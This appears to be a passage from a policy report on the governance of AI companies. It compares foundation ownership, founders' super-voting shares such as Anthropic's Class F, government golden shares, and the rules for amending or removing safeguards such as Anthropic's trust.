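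The foundation got what it wanted within a month, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit board had to reverse its dismissal of Altman within days. The two bodies had similar formal power, but the foundation had its candidates ready, left the new chief executive in place and gave the staff no reason to leave. Four employee-elected directors also kept their seats. Anthropic's trust could not repeat what the Danish foundation did, because it can replace only three of the company's seven directors by itself.

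Still, the dispute was about how to run a drug company that had lost momentum. Any large shareholder might have done the same, and the episode gives no evidence that the foundation would accept lower sales for the sake of its purpose. According to BioSpace, Sørensen told investors that this was "not at all a procedure and process and governance that we want" for the future and that he planned to stay for two to three years.

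In the other test, the owner tried to give up control. Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, had put most of his fortune into a trust for a school for orphans. In July 2002 the trust announced that it was considering selling its controlling stake in Hershey Foods, about a third of the equity, to diversify its investments (Education Week, 2002). The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company.

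Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court, and Judge Warren Morgan temporarily barred the trust from agreeing to a sale. A higher court upheld his order on 18 September in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002). Morgan's main concerns were that a buyer would probably cut jobs in Hershey, that a completed sale could not be reversed, and that the school already had more income than it needed. State law did not require the trustees to diversify. Only four of the 17 trustees lived near Hershey. The trustees settled with the state and voted against selling, so no court decided whether they had the right to sell.

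The case shows that an outside supervisor can stop trustees from selling control, even when the trust document gives them wide discretion over investments. It is less clear whether Fisher protected the trust's purpose, because the money was for needy children, and a safer, more varied portfolio might well have served them better. The company still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments in 2016, according to Fortune (2016). Fisher was also running for governor when he intervened, and the people who stood to lose their jobs could vote. California's attorney general has a comparable conflict of interest over OpenAI.

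### Denmark's foundation supervisor

A self-selecting board can neglect its charter without any shareholder noticing. In Denmark, a government agency called the Danish Business Authority addresses this by registering and supervising enterprise foundations. Charter changes and unusual transactions need its approval, and it can remove directors who seriously neglect their duties. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* notes that foundations must also follow a governance code or explain why they do not. Thomsen knows of no other country with a statute specifically for enterprise foundations.

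Other countries may copy parts of this. The European Law Institute's *ELI European Enterprise Foundations Model Law* (2025) is a draft law that legislatures can adopt. It would require a public authority to approve charter amendments, and foundations created to own a particular business would face stricter conditions for selling it, according to Philea (2026), an association of European foundations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation helped pay for the draft's publication.

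A supervisor of this kind checks whether the foundation follows its charter and does not inspect the company's products. Novo Nordisk's medicines need approval from drug regulators whoever owns the company, so the foundation has never been the public's main protection against an unsafe drug.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Finance is the hardest condition to reproduce. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund most of their growth from their own cash flow, and Thomsen calls limited access to new equity the model's most important weakness. Bosch spent €7.9 billion on research and development in 2025, out of sales of €91 billion. Anthropic's listing alone raised enough to cover that budget for more than ten years. Foundation-owned companies can do intensive research, and they account for over 30 per cent of Danish corporate research, but the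 model is hard to apply to companies that need outside capital on the scale of Anthropic's listing before they become profitable.

Special voting rights solve part of the problem by letting a foundation keep control with a minority stake, as the OpenAI Foundation does with 26 per cent and Novo Nordisk's foundation does with 28 per cent. But the foundation still depends on investors to fund the company, even if they cannot outvote it. Schröder and Thomsen found that private foundation-owned firms invested more and were more profitable than listed ones, and suggest that outside shareholders' demand for short-term earnings could be the reason. This suggests that Anthropic could face the same pressure now that its shares trade publicly.

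The pace of development also affects how closely a foundation can supervise a company. A new drug takes many years to develop, so a foundation's board that meets every few weeks can follow its progress. AI developers release important models several times a year, and staff may have only days to decide whether a worrying test result should stop a release. Part-time trustees can hardly supervise individual releases at that pace, though they can still choose good directors.

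Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned firms performed especially well in industries such as life sciences, where customers struggle to judge quality and so may value an owner with less reason to cheat them. This condition does seem to apply to AI, because buyers of AI systems also struggle to judge quality.

The research is also relevant to OpenAI, whose two boards have mostly the same members. Hansmann reports in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* that foundation-owned companies did better financially when the foundation's board kept some distance from management, probably because distance led the board to judge the company more as an outside owner would. Thomsen adds that the best foundations are active owners with seats on the company's board, so complete separation would probably be a mistake too.

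The two attorneys general who oversee OpenAI resemble Pennsylvania's attorney general more than Denmark's specialist agency. Anthropic's trust has no such outside supervisor, so changes to its terms do not require the official approval that a Danish foundation needs to amend its charter.

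## Founder control through special voting shares

The Novo Nordisk Foundation can outvote the investors who own most of Novo Nordisk because its shares carry extra votes. American technology founders use the same device to keep control for themselves. They sell shares with one vote or none to the public and hold super-voting shares, which usually carry ten votes each.

### How a small stake becomes a majority

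Suppose a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder's share of the votes is

$$\frac{10x}{10x + (1 - x)},$$

which equals one half when 10*x* = 1 − *x*, so *x* = 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. Any founder who owns more than that can win every ordinary shareholder vote.

The founder's percentage falls when the company issues more one-vote shares. It also falls when he sells, because super-voting shares normally become one-vote shares when sold. A third class of shares with no votes avoids both problems. If the company gives every shareholder one non-voting share for each share they own, a founder at the 9.1 per cent threshold can sell all his non-voting shares and still have half the votes with about 4.5 per cent of the equity.

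Google issued non-voting shares in 2014. Shareholders had sued, and Google settled by promising to compensate them if the non-voting shares traded too far below the voting ones. It later owed them $522 million, according to CNA's *Explainer-Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*.

| Company | Controlling holders | Share of votes | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | about half | a little over a tenth |
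| Meta (October 2026) | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.6% | 13.4% |
| SpaceX (before its listing) | Elon Musk | about 85% | at least 45% |
| Anthropic (after its listing) | Seven co-founders together | about 61% | about 13% |

The Alphabet figures are approximate and reflect the founders' position as generally understood. Musk's equity is an estimate based on Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*, which put his holding at around 94 per cent of the ten-vote shares. Under SpaceX's original registration statement, holders of those shares also elect a majority of the board without other shareholders' votes.

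SpaceX gives its founder more control than most founder-led companies do. Only the holders of ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so in practice his removal would require his own vote. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk says in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) that this is "not common", because the board usually decides whether to dismiss a chief executive.

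### Anthropic's Class F share

Anthropic's founders hold one special share, called Class F, through a company called Founder LLC. The first draft of Anthropic's registration statement did not include the share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic added it in a later draft, before any public investor had bought shares.

A ten-vote share has a fixed number of votes, but the Class F share has a fixed percentage: 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. If the ordinary Class A shares have *V* votes between them, the Class F share has

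$$\frac{0.501}{0.499}\,V \approx 1.004\,V.$$

Issuing more Class A stock raises *V*, which gives the Class F share more votes. The founders' holdings suggest that there are about 7.5 billion Class A shares. If Anthropic sold another billion, the Class F share would gain slightly more than a billion votes. Zuckerberg's control depends on how many shares he keeps, whereas this formula would give Founder LLC its majority even if the founders owned almost nothing.

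The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each of them about 1.6 per cent of the total vote, Financial Express reports. This brings the seven's combined vote to about 61 per cent if they vote together. They own roughly 13 per cent of the company, based on Freedom Bunker's estimate of 13.2 billion shares outstanding. As a group, they are therefore in almost the same position as Zuckerberg, except that they cannot choose a majority of the board by themselves.

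Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven are enough, though some decisions need a larger majority. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided there is a quorum, so ordinary shareholders in effect decide. For example, if one founder has left, the other six divide three against three, and Class A holders vote 60 to 40 for a proposal, the Class F votes also go 60 to 40 and the proposal passes.

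The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. It lapses if Founder LLC dissolves or if the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 days in a row. In the second case, a 450-day transition follows, and Anthropic then takes the share back without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The 90 days and the transition together take about 18 months.

Four of the seven founders could therefore leave without ending the arrangement. The remaining three would decide by majority, so two of them, possibly Dario and Daniela Amodei, could direct most of the company's votes.

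After the share lapses, the Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust does not. The board's staggered three-year terms will also begin then, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. In Delaware, shareholders can normally remove directors on such a board only for cause, so a hostile buyer would have to wait for their terms to end. That buyer could not win a board majority while the trust keeps its own share, so the staggered terms would matter much more if the trust had lost its power too.

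### The other share classes and the Nasdaq exemption

Class N shares carry a full financial interest but generally no vote. Google and Amazon hold them, as does the fund to which Anthropic has pledged stock for public benefit, according to thezvi. They usually become Class A shares when the holder sells to an unrelated buyer. Class N shares let Anthropic raise large sums from its suppliers without selling them votes, while Microsoft's consent rights gave it a veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. Google and Amazon still have influence because Anthropic depends on their computing power.

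Class E shares carry votes on a few special matters but no financial interest, and they expire with the Class F share. thezvi reports that Anthropic gives them to employees other than the founders, almost entirely in proportion to the stock each has pledged to charity. This gives more say to employees who pledge more, but a pledge doesn't guarantee that an employee puts safety ahead of growth.

Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and independent committees to set pay and nominate directors. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic uses the exemption only for its nominating committee. Financial Express reports that most of its directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and pay committees.

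Legal 500 attributes Anthropic's controlled-company status to the Class F share, but UA.News, citing CNBC's report on the prospectus, attributes it to the trust. If UA.News is right, Anthropic can keep using the exemption for controlled companies after the founders lose their special votes.

### A shield, and for whom

Founders usually defend special voting shares as protection from investors who want quick profits, and this has some basis. Emmanuel Faber lost his job at Danone within months after two investment firms began campaigning against him. He could have survived the campaign with shares like Zuckerberg's.

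Newspapers have made the same argument for longer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also likens Anthropic's structure to that of the New York Times, where a family trust holds most of a special class of shares that elects about 70 per cent of the directors. A Morgan Stanley fund campaigned against the arrangement, and in 2007 the holders of about 42 per cent of the ordinary shares withheld their votes from directors in protest. The family kept its special shares, and the fund sold its stake. The newspaper later built a large digital subscription business, though it is unclear whether impatient shareholders would have allowed it.

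But the same votes also protect a founder from shareholders who want him to be more careful. Meta's shareholders have repeatedly asked the company to report on the harm its services do to children. Zuckerberg can defeat these proposals even if everyone else supports them. The published totals combine the two classes of shares, so support among other shareholders has to be estimated. If Zuckerberg votes against a proposal and every share votes, one that gets 20 per cent of the total has the backing of

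$$\frac{20}{100 - 60.6} \approx 51\%$$

of the votes he does not control. A child-safety proposal in 2024 got a little under a fifth of the total, so roughly half of the other votes probably went to it.

The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder proposals on the subject. Most such proposals ask only for a report and do not bind the board, so nobody can show that passing one would have prevented the harm. Still, the investors wanted more caution, and the founder's votes let the company ignore them. Anthropic's shareholders also could not pass a similar proposal if four founders opposed it.

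One worry about founder control is that the mission depends on people nobody can remove. When Musk was asking for more votes at Tesla, the carmaker he also runs, he said he wanted enough control to steer the company, but not so much that he couldn't be "thrown out if I go crazy". He has more control than that at SpaceX, which owns xAI.

This objection applies less to Anthropic's structure, because the Class F share cannot stop the board from dismissing Dario Amodei as chief executive. The founders as a group are much safer, since public shareholders cannot take that share from them or outvote them.

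### What shareholders can take to court

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder may still be able to sue him. James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, sued Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors in October 2022. He argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so they lose money overall if Meta raises its own profits by damaging public health or the rule of law. He said the directors owed their duties to shareholders as diversified investors and should have considered those losses. Lynn Stout had made much the same argument against shareholder primacy.

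The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* on 30 April 2024. According to Mondaq's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*, the court ruled that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that company and need not protect shareholders' other investments. The judge, Travis Laster, thought the point so basic that no Delaware court had needed to state it before. Bainbridge (2024), a law professor, quotes Laster on this point in *Some Preliminary Thoughts About VC Laster's New Delaware Chancery Court Opinion* and reads the decision as confirming that Delaware follows *Dodge v. Ford*.

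McRitchie would have lost the same argument at a company with one vote per share, so the case is not evidence against founder control as such. But under the ruling, Meta's shareholders have no way to make the company weigh the harm it does to others, because they cannot outvote Zuckerberg and his duties to them do not cover that harm. A PBC's directors must at least consider such harm.

Shareholders have done better when a founder stood to gain personally. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give its shareholders non-voting Class C shares, as Google had done. A committee of directors had asked Zuckerberg to agree that his special votes would end if he died, became disabled, left the company or greatly reduced his stake, but he refused. The three directors negotiating with him at one point discussed resigning, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained*. The two sides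 eventually agreed to limit how quickly he could sell his shares, and he promised to stay in California for eight years.

Meta said it needed the new shares to pay for AI. But on the October figures, it could issue about 1.2 billion more one-vote shares before Zuckerberg's votes fell to 50 per cent. At Meta's value of about $1.7 trillion, that would raise some $800 billion, if the share price held and he sold nothing. Meta forecast internally that it would need hundreds of billions over several years, so it could probably raise the money without ending his majority. More distinctively, the plan would let him sell up to half his stake without losing any votes. If he sold half, he would have 60.6 per cent of the votes with about 6.7 per cent of the equity.

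Fakti's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg's Billion-Dollar Scheme* reports that ten shareholder lawsuits followed and that Meta agreed not to issue the shares before the trial, which begins on 19 April 2027. The agreement also delays a planned $60 billion share sale, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. In 2017, Meta dropped a similar plan shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify. A founder with a majority of the votes can therefore still face serious resistance in court when he uses them to enrich himself.

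SpaceX has left its shareholders less room to sue. Investors need 3 per cent of the stock to bring a case, a stake that would be worth at least $45 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before its listing, and they must take their claims to arbitration individually.

### Should special votes expire?

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that special votes make less sense as a company ages, because the founder's skills go out of date and, as he sells shares, he bears less of the cost of his own mistakes. They proposed that the votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected with the founder agree to extend them.

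Studies of share prices give this some support. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found in *Extreme Governance* (2010) that American companies with two share classes were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when insiders had more of the votes. The evidence was weaker once they tried to rule out an effect of a company's value on its share structure. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compared companies with two share classes to similar single-class ones. Those with two classes tended to be worth more when they listed, but the advantage disappeared after roughly six to nine years.

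In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, examined more than 150 listings. He found that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent special votes traded at a significant discount to those whose special votes had an expiry date. The expiry date may not explain the difference, because founders who accept one may run better companies in other ways. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon objected to fixed expiry dates in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), arguing that any fixed period is arbitrary and that founders may behave worse as the date they lose control approaches.

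These studies all measure what shares are worth, so they cannot show whether founders stay loyal to a mission. Loyalty could even appear as a failure in them, since a founder who gave up revenue for safety would lower the share price. Anthropic's founders have promised 80 per cent of their shares to charity, which would cut their stake from about 13 per cent of the company to less than 3 per cent without reducing the Class F share's votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel would regard that gap between ownership and voting power as dangerous, but it could help a mission because the founders would gain less money from a hasty release.

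The usual time limit might also be too long for an AI developer. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds, recommends a limit of seven years. At Anthropic, that limit would run until November 2033, and thezvi expects the Class F share to last until well after the company thinks AI will have transformed the world. If the term were shorter, someone would have to decide whether to renew it. Giving that decision to the Class A holders would return power to the investors from whom the founders say they need protection.

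## Golden shares and government stakes

Unlike super-voting shares, which let a founder win shareholder votes, a golden share lets its holder veto certain named decisions. It has little or no economic value and usually gives the holder no say in ordinary business. Governments developed golden shares for state companies they were selling, and the US government now holds one in a steelmaker.

How much a golden share protects depends on who holds it, which decisions it covers, how long it lasts and whether a court can review the holder's decision. It only lets the holder block decisions. In the earlier example of a profitable model that needs three more months of testing, a holder with a veto over releases could refuse consent until the tests were finished, but could not make the company run good tests. The OpenAI Foundation's right to refuse a sale or a change of mission is closer to a golden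 share than Anthropic's Class T share, which is chiefly a power to elect directors.

### British privatizations and the European rulings

Margaret Thatcher's government kept golden shares in many of the companies it privatized in the 1980s. Typically a minister held one special share with a face value of £1. Under the company's articles, certain acts, such as lifting a limit on how much any one investor could own, counted as changes to that share's rights and so required the minister's consent. This let the government block a takeover without keeping any money in the company.

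Ministers did not have to use this power. Jaguar's golden share, which was due to expire at the end of 1990, stopped any investor from owning more than 15 per cent of the carmaker. When Ford wanted to buy Jaguar in 1989, the government gave up the protection early, and Ford paid about £1.6 billion for the company.

Other European governments copied the device, and the European Court of Justice struck down many of their golden shares for discouraging investors from other member states. In June 2002, for example, it ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Under a 1993 decree, investors needed the economy minister's approval before their holdings passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company. The minister could also block the sale of four important subsidiaries. The court accepted that protecting oil supplies in a crisis could justify some restrictions. But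 it held that the minister's discretion was too wide, because the decree gave no criteria for refusing consent and investors could not predict the decision.

On the same day the court upheld Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies. The Belgian minister could oppose only decisions about strategic assets such as pipelines. The minister also had to act by a deadline, give reasons connected with energy supply and defend them in court if challenged. A European government that wanted a veto over an AI developer would probably need similar limits. Published criteria would also help the public judge whether a minister had used the veto properly, but would not oblige the minister to use it.

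### China's 1 per cent stakes

Chinese state bodies usually buy about 1 per cent of a technology company's subsidiary and receive a seat on its board. China calls these stakes "special management shares". In April 2021 a firm owned by three state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The state-owned firm appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, Wu Shugang, who had worked for the regulator.

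Press reports said Wu had a say in strategy, investment, senior appointments and the content on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. ByteDance replied that the subsidiary held licences for some of the company's services in China and had nothing to do with TikTok.

*The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, a Hindustan Times opinion article, describes China's golden shares as giving the Communist Party veto rights over corporate decisions. One director out of three cannot outvote the other two, so a veto would have to come from the subsidiary's articles of association or, in practice, from the regulator's power over its licences. China controlled what these platforms published long before 2021, so it is hard to tell how much control the stake added.

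### U.S. Steel's golden share and the stake in Intel

The US government obtained its first golden share in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. President Biden had blocked the purchase on national security grounds. President Trump allowed it in return for a security agreement, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review article. The agreement lets the government appoint one independent director. PublicSource and The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* report that the company also needs consent to:

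- reduce the $11 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad;
- transfer production or jobs out of the United States;
- close or idle plants;
- buy competing American businesses.

Under U.S. Steel's charter, anything the company does without the required consent is void. The consent must come from Trump or his representative while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) confirmed that he held the golden share and named a Commerce Department official to use its powers.

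The Daily Upside reports that Nippon Steel wanted these powers to end after three or four years, but the government insisted on a permanent share. Some individual vetoes do expire, including the one over plant closures.

The government used the share within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced it would close its works in Granite City, Illinois, which employed about 800 people. The administration vetoed the closure, and the company dropped the plan. This is unusually clear evidence that a golden share can change a company's conduct. It also shows how broadly a government can interpret national security, since the immediate effect was to protect jobs in one town.

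Courts would have little power to intervene. According to the Harvard Law Review article, they cannot review a president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security. They can review the terms of the resulting agreement, but the government defines the threat those terms must address. Companies can still bring constitutional claims. By contrast, a European minister with this much discretion would probably lose in court under the Elf-Aquitaine ruling.

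In August 2025 the government took a different kind of stake in the chipmaker Intel, buying about 9.9 per cent of its ordinary shares for $8.9 billion. It became Intel's largest shareholder but received no board seats, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that the government can buy another 5 per cent if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. The purchase would dilute the other shareholders, which gives Intel a reason to keep the factories, but the government cannot block a sale.

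The two deals also give the government different financial interests. The U.S. Steel share confers no economic benefit and the government cannot sell it, according to the law firm Cravath. With Intel, the government loses money if a decision hurts the share price. Its stake has been worth as much as $61 billion and later fell to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

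### Veto shares in steward-owned companies

Some steward-owned companies give a golden share to an independent foundation. The people who run the business keep nearly all the votes, and the foundation can block only a sale of the company or a change to the rules that protect the company's purpose. The German search engine Ecosia, which spends its profits on climate projects, adopted this arrangement in 2018 and gave the share to the Purpose Foundation.

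The foundation has no say over products, plant closures or senior appointments, so it needs few staff and little technical knowledge. It rarely has to decide anything, and its charter commits it to refusing changes that would let the owners sell control for private gain. Thatcher's ministers, by contrast, were free to let Ford buy Jaguar.

For an AI developer, this arrangement would block one way of abandoning the mission but few others. The foundation could stop a careless buyer from acquiring the company, but it could not stop the company's own managers from releasing a dangerous model. Such a veto also would not have kept Inflection's founders and staff from moving to Microsoft, because the company was never sold.

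### Proposals for AI developers

As of December 2026, no government is known to hold a golden share in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other leading American AI developer. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and the Gulf have bought ordinary stakes in some of these companies, and France's public investment bank owns part of Mistral. None of these investors is known to have a veto.

The nearest examples are in China, where state funds have taken 1 per cent stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the country's leading AI developers. But these stakes are mostly in media businesses, and the state's reported powers at ByteDance concern what Chinese users can see rather than whether its models are safe.

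The US government has been buying stakes in other industries. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, published after 23 November 2026, uses a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but worried about legal problems. He also told TIME that the government might invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

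In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of OpenAI if rivals such as Google and Anthropic did the same. The shares would go into a public fund, and the plan would need approval from Congress, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its contribution would have been worth nearly $43 billion. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, notes that Altman's suggestions did not include seats on the board, and no report mentions a veto.

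A bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would take half the stock of every large AI company as a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Fortune (2026) reports that the government would also get equal representation on company boards.

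This would be ordinary equity on an enormous scale rather than a golden share, and its blocking power would vary between companies. Where each share has one vote, half the votes are enough to defeat anything that needs a majority. At Anthropic, the founders' Class F share leaves the Class A shares with only 49.9 per cent of the general shareholder vote. If the fund owned half the Class A shares and the founders kept Class F, the fund would have

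$$0.5 \times 49.9\% \approx 25\%$$

of the total. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a tax on all outstanding equity interests "in exact proportion". It does not explain what that would mean for a company that is largely controlled through two single shares. Most decisions about releasing models never reach a shareholder vote anyway, so the board seats would probably matter more.

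The commission would have to promote public safety, and one member would be an expert on AI safety. But it would also have to promote workers' welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the summary does not rank these goals. The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, which gives the commission a reason to want share prices to rise. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares. Selling 5 per cent of its holding each year would reduce a 50 per cent stake to about 30 per cent after a decade.

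### Would a public veto make AI development safer?

A government golden share is attractive mainly because investors cannot buy it. Unlike Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's old cap on returns, a non-transferable share would not depend on what investors would accept.

The Harvard Law Review article adds that a golden share is more flexible than the fixed conditions regulators usually impose, because the company can try to persuade the government to allow a particular action. That could suit AI, where nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. But the article warns that a veto may not be enough when the risk is very high.

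Political use is the most obvious danger. According to the opinion article in Hindustan Times, the French government used its stake in Renault to prevent plant closures, and politicians will interfere with AI companies in the same way. A golden share also adds caution only if the person who holds the veto is cautious. Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development, citing competition with China. If the government held a golden share in an AI developer on U.S. Steel's terms in December 2026, he would decide whether to use it.

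Government ownership creates another problem because the state also regulates these companies. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a government with stakes in companies is like a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that Norway's large holdings in oil companies made its government dependent on them without making them greener. The post recommends treating the public's share of the profits and the public's influence over companies as separate goals.

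This conflict is much weaker for a golden share that pays nothing. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026) uses the term for any partial government stake and warns of stagnation and cronyism, but much of its evidence is about state ownership in general. It also objects that government involvement would slow development, but that will not persuade people who think AI developers are moving too fast. On safety, OpenAI's 5 per cent offer looks worse than a pure golden share, because it would give the government a financial interest in the company's growth but no new power to restrain it.

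Even a well-designed veto would not oblige the government to protect the public. The U.S. Steel share lets officials block certain decisions, but no published term requires them to. If a future administration allowed a reckless release because it wanted to beat China, the public would probably be unable to challenge that decision in court.

The government can also stop some releases without owning anything. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* reports that in 2026 the government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to temporarily cut off access to its most advanced models, and that OpenAI delayed the wider launch of a model at the government's request. A golden share would therefore add less to the government's power over releases than to its power over changes to the company itself. At Anthropic, it could give the government a veto over repealing the public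 benefit clause or ending the trust, neither of which currently requires approval from a public authority.

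## How safeguards can be amended or removed

Where a safeguard is written determines whose approval a company needs to change or remove it. The table lists these places from the one that is usually easiest to change to the hardest.

| Where the safeguard is written | Who must consent to a change | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Management, sometimes the board | Anyone, if the company publishes the policy |
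| Bylaws (internal rules on meetings, elections and committees) | The shareholders or, at most companies, the board alone | The public within days if the company is listed; otherwise perhaps only insiders |
| Charter | The board, a majority of the votes, and any class of shares whose rights the change harms | Anyone who asks the state for a copy |
| Contract | Everyone who signed it | The signatories, unless securities rules require the company to file it |
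| Trust agreement | Whoever the agreement names | The trustees and the company, perhaps nobody else |
| Agreement with an attorney general | The company or charity, and the attorney general | The attorney general, who may publish it |
| Statute | The legislature | Everyone |

A contract or trust agreement gives a safeguard much less protection if the same people represent both parties. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets its right of approval from a contract between the company and the Foundation, and nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

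A public record doesn't help much if nobody reads it. Anthropic's 2021 charter committed the company to developing AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's "long term benefit". The blogger Willison (2026) found the change in filings that another writer had obtained from the State of Delaware. The new wording is arguably better, but hardly anyone outside the company had noticed it.

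### Amending a charter in Delaware

A Delaware company's board must approve a charter amendment and recommend it to the shareholders, who can't propose one over the board's objection. Holders of a majority of all outstanding votes must then agree, so an unvoted share counts as a vote against. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, that class also votes separately. The company then files the amendment with the state.

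A charter can set a higher threshold, and the company then needs the same higher vote to remove it. This is a supermajority lock.

The separate class vote does not always protect a class's rights, because a company can sometimes erase them by merging with a shell company created for the purpose. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Delaware's Supreme Court gave preferred shareholders a vote on such a merger, but only because their charter rights covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The protection a special share offers may therefore depend on whether the charter includes similar wording.

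Delaware has made it much easier to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). The 2013 statute required the consent of two-thirds of every class of shares, including classes that normally had no vote. In 2015 the legislature reduced this to two-thirds of the voting stock. In 2020 it repealed the special rule, so a simple majority is now enough unless the company's charter requires more. The easier exit may have persuaded some cautious companies to become PBCs. But any PBC that had relied on the statute's two-thirds vote lost that protection without its shareholders having any say.

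Under the default rule, Anthropic's founders could use their Class F share to supply the whole shareholder vote needed to leave PBC status, though they would still need a majority of the board. The trust's separate class vote probably wouldn't stop them, because deleting the public benefit clause would leave the trust's right to elect directors intact. This would change only if the charter that took effect at the listing set a higher threshold.

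### Anthropic's override of the trust

Anthropic's outside lawyers described three ways to change the trust in a 2023 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Anthropic also designed an override that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement.

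The lawyers called this last route "a kind of failsafe" that protects shareholders from the trustees, and said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. The same rules applied to the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company. One of those contracts lets the trustees request information from the company, so shareholders with enough votes could have ended that right while leaving the trust in place.

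Critics feared that the override left the trust powerless, since trustees who displeased investors might lose their powers. The required majority was secret until *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quoted it from the charter. At first, changing the trust's rights in the charter took either 75 per cent of the voting power or a simple majority in each of three groups: the founders, the first outside investors and the later investors. In late 2025 the overall threshold rose to 85 per cent, and the thresholds for the founders and the later investors rose to 75 per cent each.

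The charter also required the consent of 75 per cent of the board, then four of its five directors. Once the trust had elected three of the five, such an amendment needed the votes of at least two of those three. This made the trust considerably safer than the critics had feared, at least from changes to the charter.

One concern is that the unpublished trust agreement might give shareholders other powers. One suspicious clause lets large shareholders enforce the trust. A commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* relayed an independent opinion that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the trust's rules, but had not verified this.

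By September 2026 the charter contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust, according to loops. Converting the trust's Class T share into an ordinary share required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. loops presumes that the override was still in the trust agreement. In June, Fortune (2026) had described the override as a "kill switch" for investors.

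Because the agreement is private, outsiders could not easily tell whether anyone had used the switch. When the trust was down to three trustees that autumn, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston wondered whether an investor supermajority had reduced its size. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus still provides for five trustees, with one seat vacant, so a supermajority almost certainly had not.

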